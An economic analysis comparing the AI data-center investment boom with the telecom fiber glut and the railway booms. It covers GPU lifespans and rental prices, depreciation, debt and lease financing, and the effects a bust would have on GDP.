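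Total demand for long-distance bandwidth grew more slowly than internet traffic because the internet used only about 10% of that bandwidth in 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40% a year. At these rates, and with internet traffic doubling each year, total demand would grow almost exactly fourfold in four years. Telecom companies overestimated how fast the internet was growing and then applied their estimate to the whole network.

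Doms gives the following capex for publicly traded telecom companies.

| Year | Capex |
|---|---|
| 1995 | $47 billion |
| 2000 | $121 billion |
| 2001 | about $91 billion |
| 2002 | $49 billion |
| 2003 | over $55 billion (estimate) |

The 2001 figure reflects a 25% fall in these companies' spending. A Census Bureau survey showed a fall of only 7%, but Doms suspected the true drop was much larger.

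Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article, so capacity that had cost $100 sold for about $12. Noam (2006) puts the industry's accumulated debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its stock market value at $4 trillion. The World Bank's report counts 23 bankrupt telecom companies, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. The bankruptcies did little to relieve the glut, because the cables remained. Dreazen warned that companies leaving bankruptcy without debts could undercut those still paying theirs.

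Most of the fall in investment was in telecom itself. Doms estimated that telecom companies accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in business spending on information technology in 2001 and nearly all of the fall in 2002. He found little evidence of overinvestment outside telecom and the dotcom companies. McCarthy of the New York Fed also concluded, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, that communications companies had probably expected too much profit and invested at an unsustainable rate in 2000.

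Telecom capital spending fell by about 60% in two years, a drop equal to 0.7% of GDP. AI investment is currently 1.5% to 2% of GDP, so a 60% fall would equal roughly 1% of GDP, although foreign hardware suppliers would bear much of the loss.

### How much of the fiber was dark

The best-known statistic from the telecom crash is that only 2.7% of installed fiber was in use in 2002. The rest was dark, meaning it carried no traffic. The World Bank's report takes the figure from Dreazen, who credited the research firm TeleGeography. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) similarly estimated that 95% of fiber was dark, and reported that many companies had run out of money just yards from the homes and businesses they meant to connect.

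These figures exaggerate the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber in it, so Doms thought it reasonable to lay spare strands while the trench was open. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts*, two analysts calculated that 3% of capacity carried active traffic, but noted that this figure left out backup capacity, about 40% of an average network, and could hide local shortages. TeleGeography found a smaller glut within cities than between them, according to Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport*.

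The consultancy TeleChoice denied that there was a widespread glut. According to its data, reported in *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001), more than 63% of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. TeleChoice left out dark fiber, which is installed but unused, and its top telecom client, Williams Communications, backed the claim. Dark fiber still affects prices, because a rival can add equipment to a spare strand much more cheaply than it can dig a new route.

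Some forecasts were too gloomy. An analyst quoted in Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake* (2002) expected much of the long-distance fiber to "rot in the ground". Noam dates the industry's partial recovery to 2004, and Ahamed describes the network as the backbone of the modern internet. If traffic doubles every year and the equipment stops improving, the share of fiber in use rises from 2.7% to 100% in just over five years, but companies with interest to pay could not wait that long.

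### How often booms end in busts

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarizes Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

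Warren and Gildea's summary doesn't explain how Gildea chose the booms or defined a bust, so we can't treat 75% as the probability of an AI bust. Historians are more likely to write about a boom that crashed, so a list compiled from histories will probably contain too many crashes. The definition of a bust also affects the median fall of 58%. If Gildea counted only falls of at least 40%, for example, the median could not be below 40%. The 58% also overstates the usual fall after a boom because it covers only the busts.

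The count also gives a boom in bicycles the same weight as one in railways. A bust in share prices does not always bring an immediate bust in construction, as Railway Mania showed.

Another study also found that bubbles are common, but its percentage isn't directly comparable with Gildea's, which is a percentage of booms. The study found that 37 of 51 innovations in the 19th and 20th centuries, or 73%, led to bubbles, according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. About 150 of Gildea's nearly 800 technologies, or 19%, had a buildout boom that went bust. The smaller study's percentage may be higher because it concentrated on famous innovations.

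Even a high chance of a crash does not make investing a mistake. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely without necessarily lowering average returns. Warren and Gildea themselves see an important difference from past busts: AI companies have so far not built ahead of paying customers.

### Krugman's prediction and the markets since

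On October 29, 2026, Krugman predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that AI would not become the largest investment boom in American history, contrary to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. He expects lenders and local opposition to make companies postpone or cancel many of the projects they have announced.

Technology companies could pay for the early buildout from their profits but now have to borrow heavily. Krugman doubts that AI will earn enough to justify the spending, partly because cheaper Chinese models are good enough for many customers. He noted that the cost of insuring several AI companies' debt against default had risen sharply since the summer. It was highest for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Oracle was also showing strain.

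Krugman also cites polls in which most Americans oppose building data centers, near their homes or anywhere in the country. Local governments increasingly refuse permits. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has repeatedly failed to get permits for a gas pipeline to power it, and New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centers.

Krugman predicts a slowdown and hopes it will prevent a collapse by deflating the bubble before companies waste much more money. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) similarly warned that the longer the surge and its financial engineering continue, the worse the damage will probably be when it ends.

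*Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that the main index of American chip stocks fell 12.25% on November 5, its worst day since March 2020, leaving it more than a third below its June peak. The Irish Times reported that Taiwan's stock index had its largest ever fall in points, and linked the fall to uncertainty about American data center policy after the midterm elections.

Two weeks later, the AI company Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Investors were clearly still willing to put money into AI, and the sale makes it less likely that Anthropic will run out of money, as Ahamed feared one of the start-ups might. But Krugman was writing about lenders, and Anthropic sold shares. The sum is only about a tenth of what the hyperscalers are expected to spend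 in 2026. It is too early to judge the other half of Krugman's prediction, because a permit refused this autumn may not reduce construction spending until next year or later.

### Whether busts begin at a particular share of GDP

If busts tended to begin when investment reached a similar share of GDP, we could estimate how close AI is to a bust. These are the peak shares in four booms, with a later figure where one is available.

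| Boom | Peak share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1838–1839 | about 2% | 1.0% (1843) |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | 2.5% (1850) |
| US railroads, early 1870s | nearly 5% to nearly 6% | not given |
| US telecom, 2000 | about 1.2% | under 0.5% (2002) |

The telecom shares are Doms's capex figures divided by US GDP of about $10.3 trillion in 2000 and $10.9 trillion in 2002.

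Investment booms have not collapsed at a consistent threshold. AI investment has already passed the share at which telecom investment collapsed. British railway investment passed 2% in 1845, the level at which the previous boom had ended, and kept growing for two more years. The threshold also depends on whether a bust starts when share prices fall or when investment does. In Railway Mania, these were about two years apart.

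*Is the AI Spending Bubble About to Burst?* (Clemen, 2026) proposes a "Rule of 25", under which a boom becomes most dangerous once total investment reaches about 25% of a year's GDP. Clemen argues that AI may have considerably further to go. American railroads could have reached 25% before 1873 with five years of investment at 5% of GDP. But British railway investment from 1844 through 1847 adds up to only about 16%, and the financial panic still came in the autumn of 1847.

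Telecom capex fits the 25% rule even less well. If it rose steadily from 1995 to 2000, it totaled about $500 billion, or 7% of 1995 GDP. The rule works for the 1990s only if it covers all investment in information technology, a much broader category that totaled roughly 24% over the same years. For AI, 25% of 2025 GDP would be about $7.6 trillion, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to pass before the end of 2032. The earlier booms give little reason to think that a bust would come no sooner than that.

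## Where AI differs from railways, power grids and fiber

Measuring booms as shares of GDP treats a dollar spent on computer chips like a dollar spent on railway track. Kedrosky thinks the two are very different. In an interview with Krugman, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (2025), he likened a data center full of chips to "a warehouse full of bananas" because the owner has to replace them so soon. He put equipment at 65–70% of a data center's cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are similar. In his example of an $8.2 billion campus, computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the power connection $0.4 billion.

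### How long AI chips last

Kedrosky attributes the short life of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, more to heat than to obsolescence. Companies run them at full capacity day and night to train AI models. He said that GPUs fail after about two and a half years on average, and that a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 of them should expect a failure every three or four hours.

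The second figure closely resembles one from Meta. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) argues that people have misread Meta's figure. While Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused only 220 of these stoppages, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

Owners replace chips much less often. NCSA, an American supercomputing center, had to replace four of its 448 A100 GPUs in about two and a half years and two of its 608 H100s in five months, or 0.36% and 0.82% per year. The H100 rate is imprecise because it rests on two replacements, but at Kedrosky's failure rate there would have been nearly 100. Cloud companies typically retire GPUs after seven to nine years, while they still work.

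The rent a chip can earn falls much sooner. These hourly prices for an H100 come from Zeoli, except the last, which comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
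| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | transaction index |

Spot and contract prices aren't directly comparable, but contract prices rose 38% in five months, which is unusual for aging computer equipment. H100 prices were still rising in late November, when Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even the A100, which Amazon first offered at $4.10 an hour in 2020, still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs only about $0.40 an hour to run.

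This evidence bears on a dispute about how companies account for the cost of servers. Companies spread that cost over a server's expected life, so a longer life means higher reported profits in the early years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that hyperscalers have lengthened server lives from three or four years to five or six. The investor Michael Burry estimates that this will understate the industry's costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper doubts that estimate, partly because a company that chooses too long a life has to report higher costs or a loss later. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five, and took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it was retiring early. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

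Rental prices suggest that five or six years is a reasonable useful life for an AI chip. But *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that an old chip that still works may have been a bad investment. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in under a year and a half. If it had rented for $2.35 an hour from the start, it would have earned about $12,000 a year and taken more than three years to pay for itself.

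### What it costs to replace $100 billion of assets

A company that owns $100 billion of assets that last 40 years, with their ages evenly spread, must spend $2.5 billion a year on replacements. If the assets last only five years, it must spend $20 billion a year.

An AI campus combines short-lived and long-lived assets. If equipment makes up two thirds of the cost of a $100 billion campus and lasts five years, and the rest lasts 40, replacement costs average about $14 billion a year. If chips last only three years, the figure rises to $23 billion. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives chips a life of one to three years, a range Zeoli traces to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer. These cost estimates assume constant prices. Computing usually gets cheaper, so replacing the same capacity should cost less, but a company whose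 rivals have faster chips may need to buy more capacity than it had before.

Short asset lives also limit how much capital can build up when investment is a given share of GDP. In an economy that isn't growing, spending 2% of GDP a year on assets that last five years builds up a stock that cost 10% of GDP, and after that all the spending goes on replacements. If the assets lasted 40 years, the stock would keep growing until it had cost 80% of GDP. AI investment could therefore match the railroads' share of GDP for decades without building up a stock as large relative to GDP, and customers would have to keep paying for that investment.

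Because AI chips have short lives, less would also be left after a crash. The owners of bankrupt fiber networks sold cables that could carry traffic for decades. AI companies would leave buildings and power connections, but as Kedrosky notes, a new owner would have to buy new chips, which are most of the cost.

A glut of chips should end sooner than a glut of cable, because chips wear out or become outdated faster. It could still take several years, because most AI chips are new. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old. By the same arithmetic, if companies stopped buying chips and each chip lasted six years, only about 12% would retire in the first two years. Owners would also prolong the glut by renting out chips at any price above the running cost. The rental price of an H100 could fall about 85% before its owner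 had reason to switch it off, which is close to the fall in bandwidth prices during the telecom crash.

### Scarce computing and unused fiber

Telecom companies built fiber for traffic that had yet to arrive, and in 2002 almost all of it was unused. AI companies are currently short of computing capacity. By March 2026, cloud companies had sold out of on-demand GPUs, and CoreWeave reported rising rental prices for the A100, the H100 and the newer H200. So far, these increases don't support Kedrosky's December 2025 prediction that small, cheap models would reduce demand for data centers.

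Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, excluding those still under construction. They don't define the revenue or explain how they spread the cost of chips over time in their summary, which could change the result. For the mixed campus above, ignoring electricity and interest, cutting the life of the equipment from six years to four raises the yearly cost by 47%. That alone would reduce 143% to about 97%.

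They also estimate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the data centers companies have committed to for the next two years. Revenue would then be 2.7 times as high as now. Since revenue currently exceeds costs by 43%, this implies that yearly costs will nearly quadruple. If revenue grew 40% a year, it would cover only about 73% of the cost. Companies could still cancel undelivered chip orders, so they have some time to react.

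Some of today's demand may also depend on the boom. Kedrosky describes Nvidia investing in companies on condition that they use its chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Other companies reserve sites and power because they fear a shortage. A start-up that pays for computing with investors' money is a real customer, but it may stop paying when they stop funding it. Rising rents are much better evidence of demand than UUNet's traffic claims, but we can't infer from them what customers will pay in 2028.

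### From cash to leases and private credit

In late 2025 the hyperscalers' capex began to exceed their cash from operations, and they raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, has since turned negative over a 12-month period for the first time since 2023.

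Much of the borrowing now happens outside the hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of Hyperion, Meta's two-gigawatt data center in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then sold $27 billion of bonds in October 2025. Debt pays for about 90% of the $30 billion project, whereas Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital at book value at the end of 2025.

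Meta, the only tenant, will rent the site under five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, but it can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the owners will put the site up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price falls below a guaranteed minimum. Meta must therefore either keep renting or guarantee the sale price, but accounting rules let it keep both obligations off its balance sheet until it chooses. Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments across the hyperscalers, $660 billion of them off the balance sheet.

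This is expensive for Meta. The bonds pay 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own debt, which adds over $5 billion in interest over their life. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it like a software company and would value it less if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure.

The $30 billion probably excludes most of the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, a complete two-gigawatt campus would cost $82 billion, including about $26 billion for the buildings and power connection. He observes that hyperscalers mostly buy computers with their own money and let outsiders finance the rest. Where this holds, the long-term debt pays for long-lived buildings. Some lenders accept GPUs as collateral, but Zeoli reports that they want repayment within three to five years. PREA Quarterly (2026),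 a real estate journal, still warns of GPUs losing their value before their leases end.

Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, are another growing source of funding. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that these funds' loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. The figure covers more than data centers because they count "big data" and cloud companies as AI. They estimate that these loans could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. AI companies pay about the same interest rates as other borrowers, which suggests that lenders consider them about equally risky. Shareholders, however, have priced in exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders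 are overestimating the profits.

The railroads that failed after 1873 and many of the telecom companies had little income beyond what their new networks earned. Hyperion's bondholders can rely on Meta's advertising business even if the data center loses money. Private credit is also a more stable source of funding than the deposits at Jay Cooke's bank, because most private credit funds lock up investors' money for years. CoreWeave is much more like the railroads because it has no older business the size of Meta's advertising business to fall back on.

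But a strong tenant can also make lenders careless. Kedrosky argues that investors focus on Meta or Google rather than the joint venture and ignore whether anyone needs the data center, which leads to overbuilding. A later BIS article adds that banks provide funding lines to these vehicles, so trouble could spread through refinancing or the guarantees. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August, based on Anthropic's example, that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of AI computing. That was before the autumn's fall in technology shares and Krugman's prediction that lenders would force a slowdown.

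### Who keeps the gains

Railway, electricity and telecom investors often lost money while their customers prospered. Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues that AI may break this pattern. A railroad charged an Iowa farmer by weight and distance. If the railroad opened up a bigger market and the farmer responded by buying machinery and growing more valuable crops, the farmer kept most of the gain. The railroad couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and it had no experience running a farm. Electric utilities likewise charged a factory by the kilowatt-hour, whatever the factory made. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and utilities could charge.

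In Kshirsagar's account, AI companies face fewer of these limits. They charge by use, and no regulator caps their prices. They can see which of their customers' products are growing, and Microsoft and Google already sell competing software. A business that rents ordinary cloud servers runs its own program on them, but one that rents an AI model also relies on the cloud company's system for much of the processing behind its product. If this lets AI companies keep more of the gains than railroads did, their investment is more likely to pay off, but less of the benefit will reach everyone else. If they fail, he expects that chips' short lives will leave little for new companies to buy cheaply.

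Regulation explains less of the railroad investors' losses than this argument suggests. Kshirsagar dates effective regulation to nearly two decades after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, long after the crashes of 1873 and 1893. Poor forecasts and competition between duplicate lines caused the earlier losses. Charging by use isn't new either, since a price per unit of AI output works much like a price per kilowatt-hour. AI companies can keep prices high only if customers have no alternatives.

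Kshirsagar sees open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as the main counterweight. Kedrosky goes further and expects many people to run AI free on their phones. He also rejects forecasts that start from the $35 trillion the world pays for labor and assume that AI companies will collect a tenth of it. If AI does the work much more cheaply, the market will no longer be worth $35 trillion, and the savings will go to whoever buys the work. AI investors would then have the same problem as railway investors.

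### What a reversal would do to the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much the boom has raised US GDP. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to compare the economy with and without the above-trend spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Total spending in these categories was about 2.5% of GDP, up from the 1.5% to 2% in estimates from earlier in the year.

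The extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, mainly because so much of it went to imports. Furman assumes that 75% of the spending goes abroad, including about 90% of what companies spend on computers but only 10% of construction. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, but only about 0.3% of GDP pays for American production. When he adds the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, the effect on GDP doubles to 0.6% and unemployment is 0.3 points lower. He leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

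These effects are much smaller than some earlier statements imply. In September 2025 Furman himself calculated that without investment in information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession". Calculations like Furman's from September assume that everything else would have stayed the same without the investment. In the simulation, imports also fall, and the Federal Reserve responds to weaker demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages housebuilding and other investment.

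If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. But the model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, so it may understate the damage if lenders fail, as they did in 1873. Other estimates are more pessimistic. In October 2025, Oxford Economics modeled a technology downturn and found that US growth would fall to 0.8% in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Aldasoro and colleagues studied six earlier investment booms in four countries and found that growth was on average more than a percentage point lower in the year after they ended. The biggest drop followed the dotcom boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP.

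Because the United States imports much of its data center equipment, foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss if spending collapsed. Kedrosky put the chipmaker TSMC at about 15% of Taiwan's GDP, so a collapse in American data center spending could hurt Taiwan far more than the United States.
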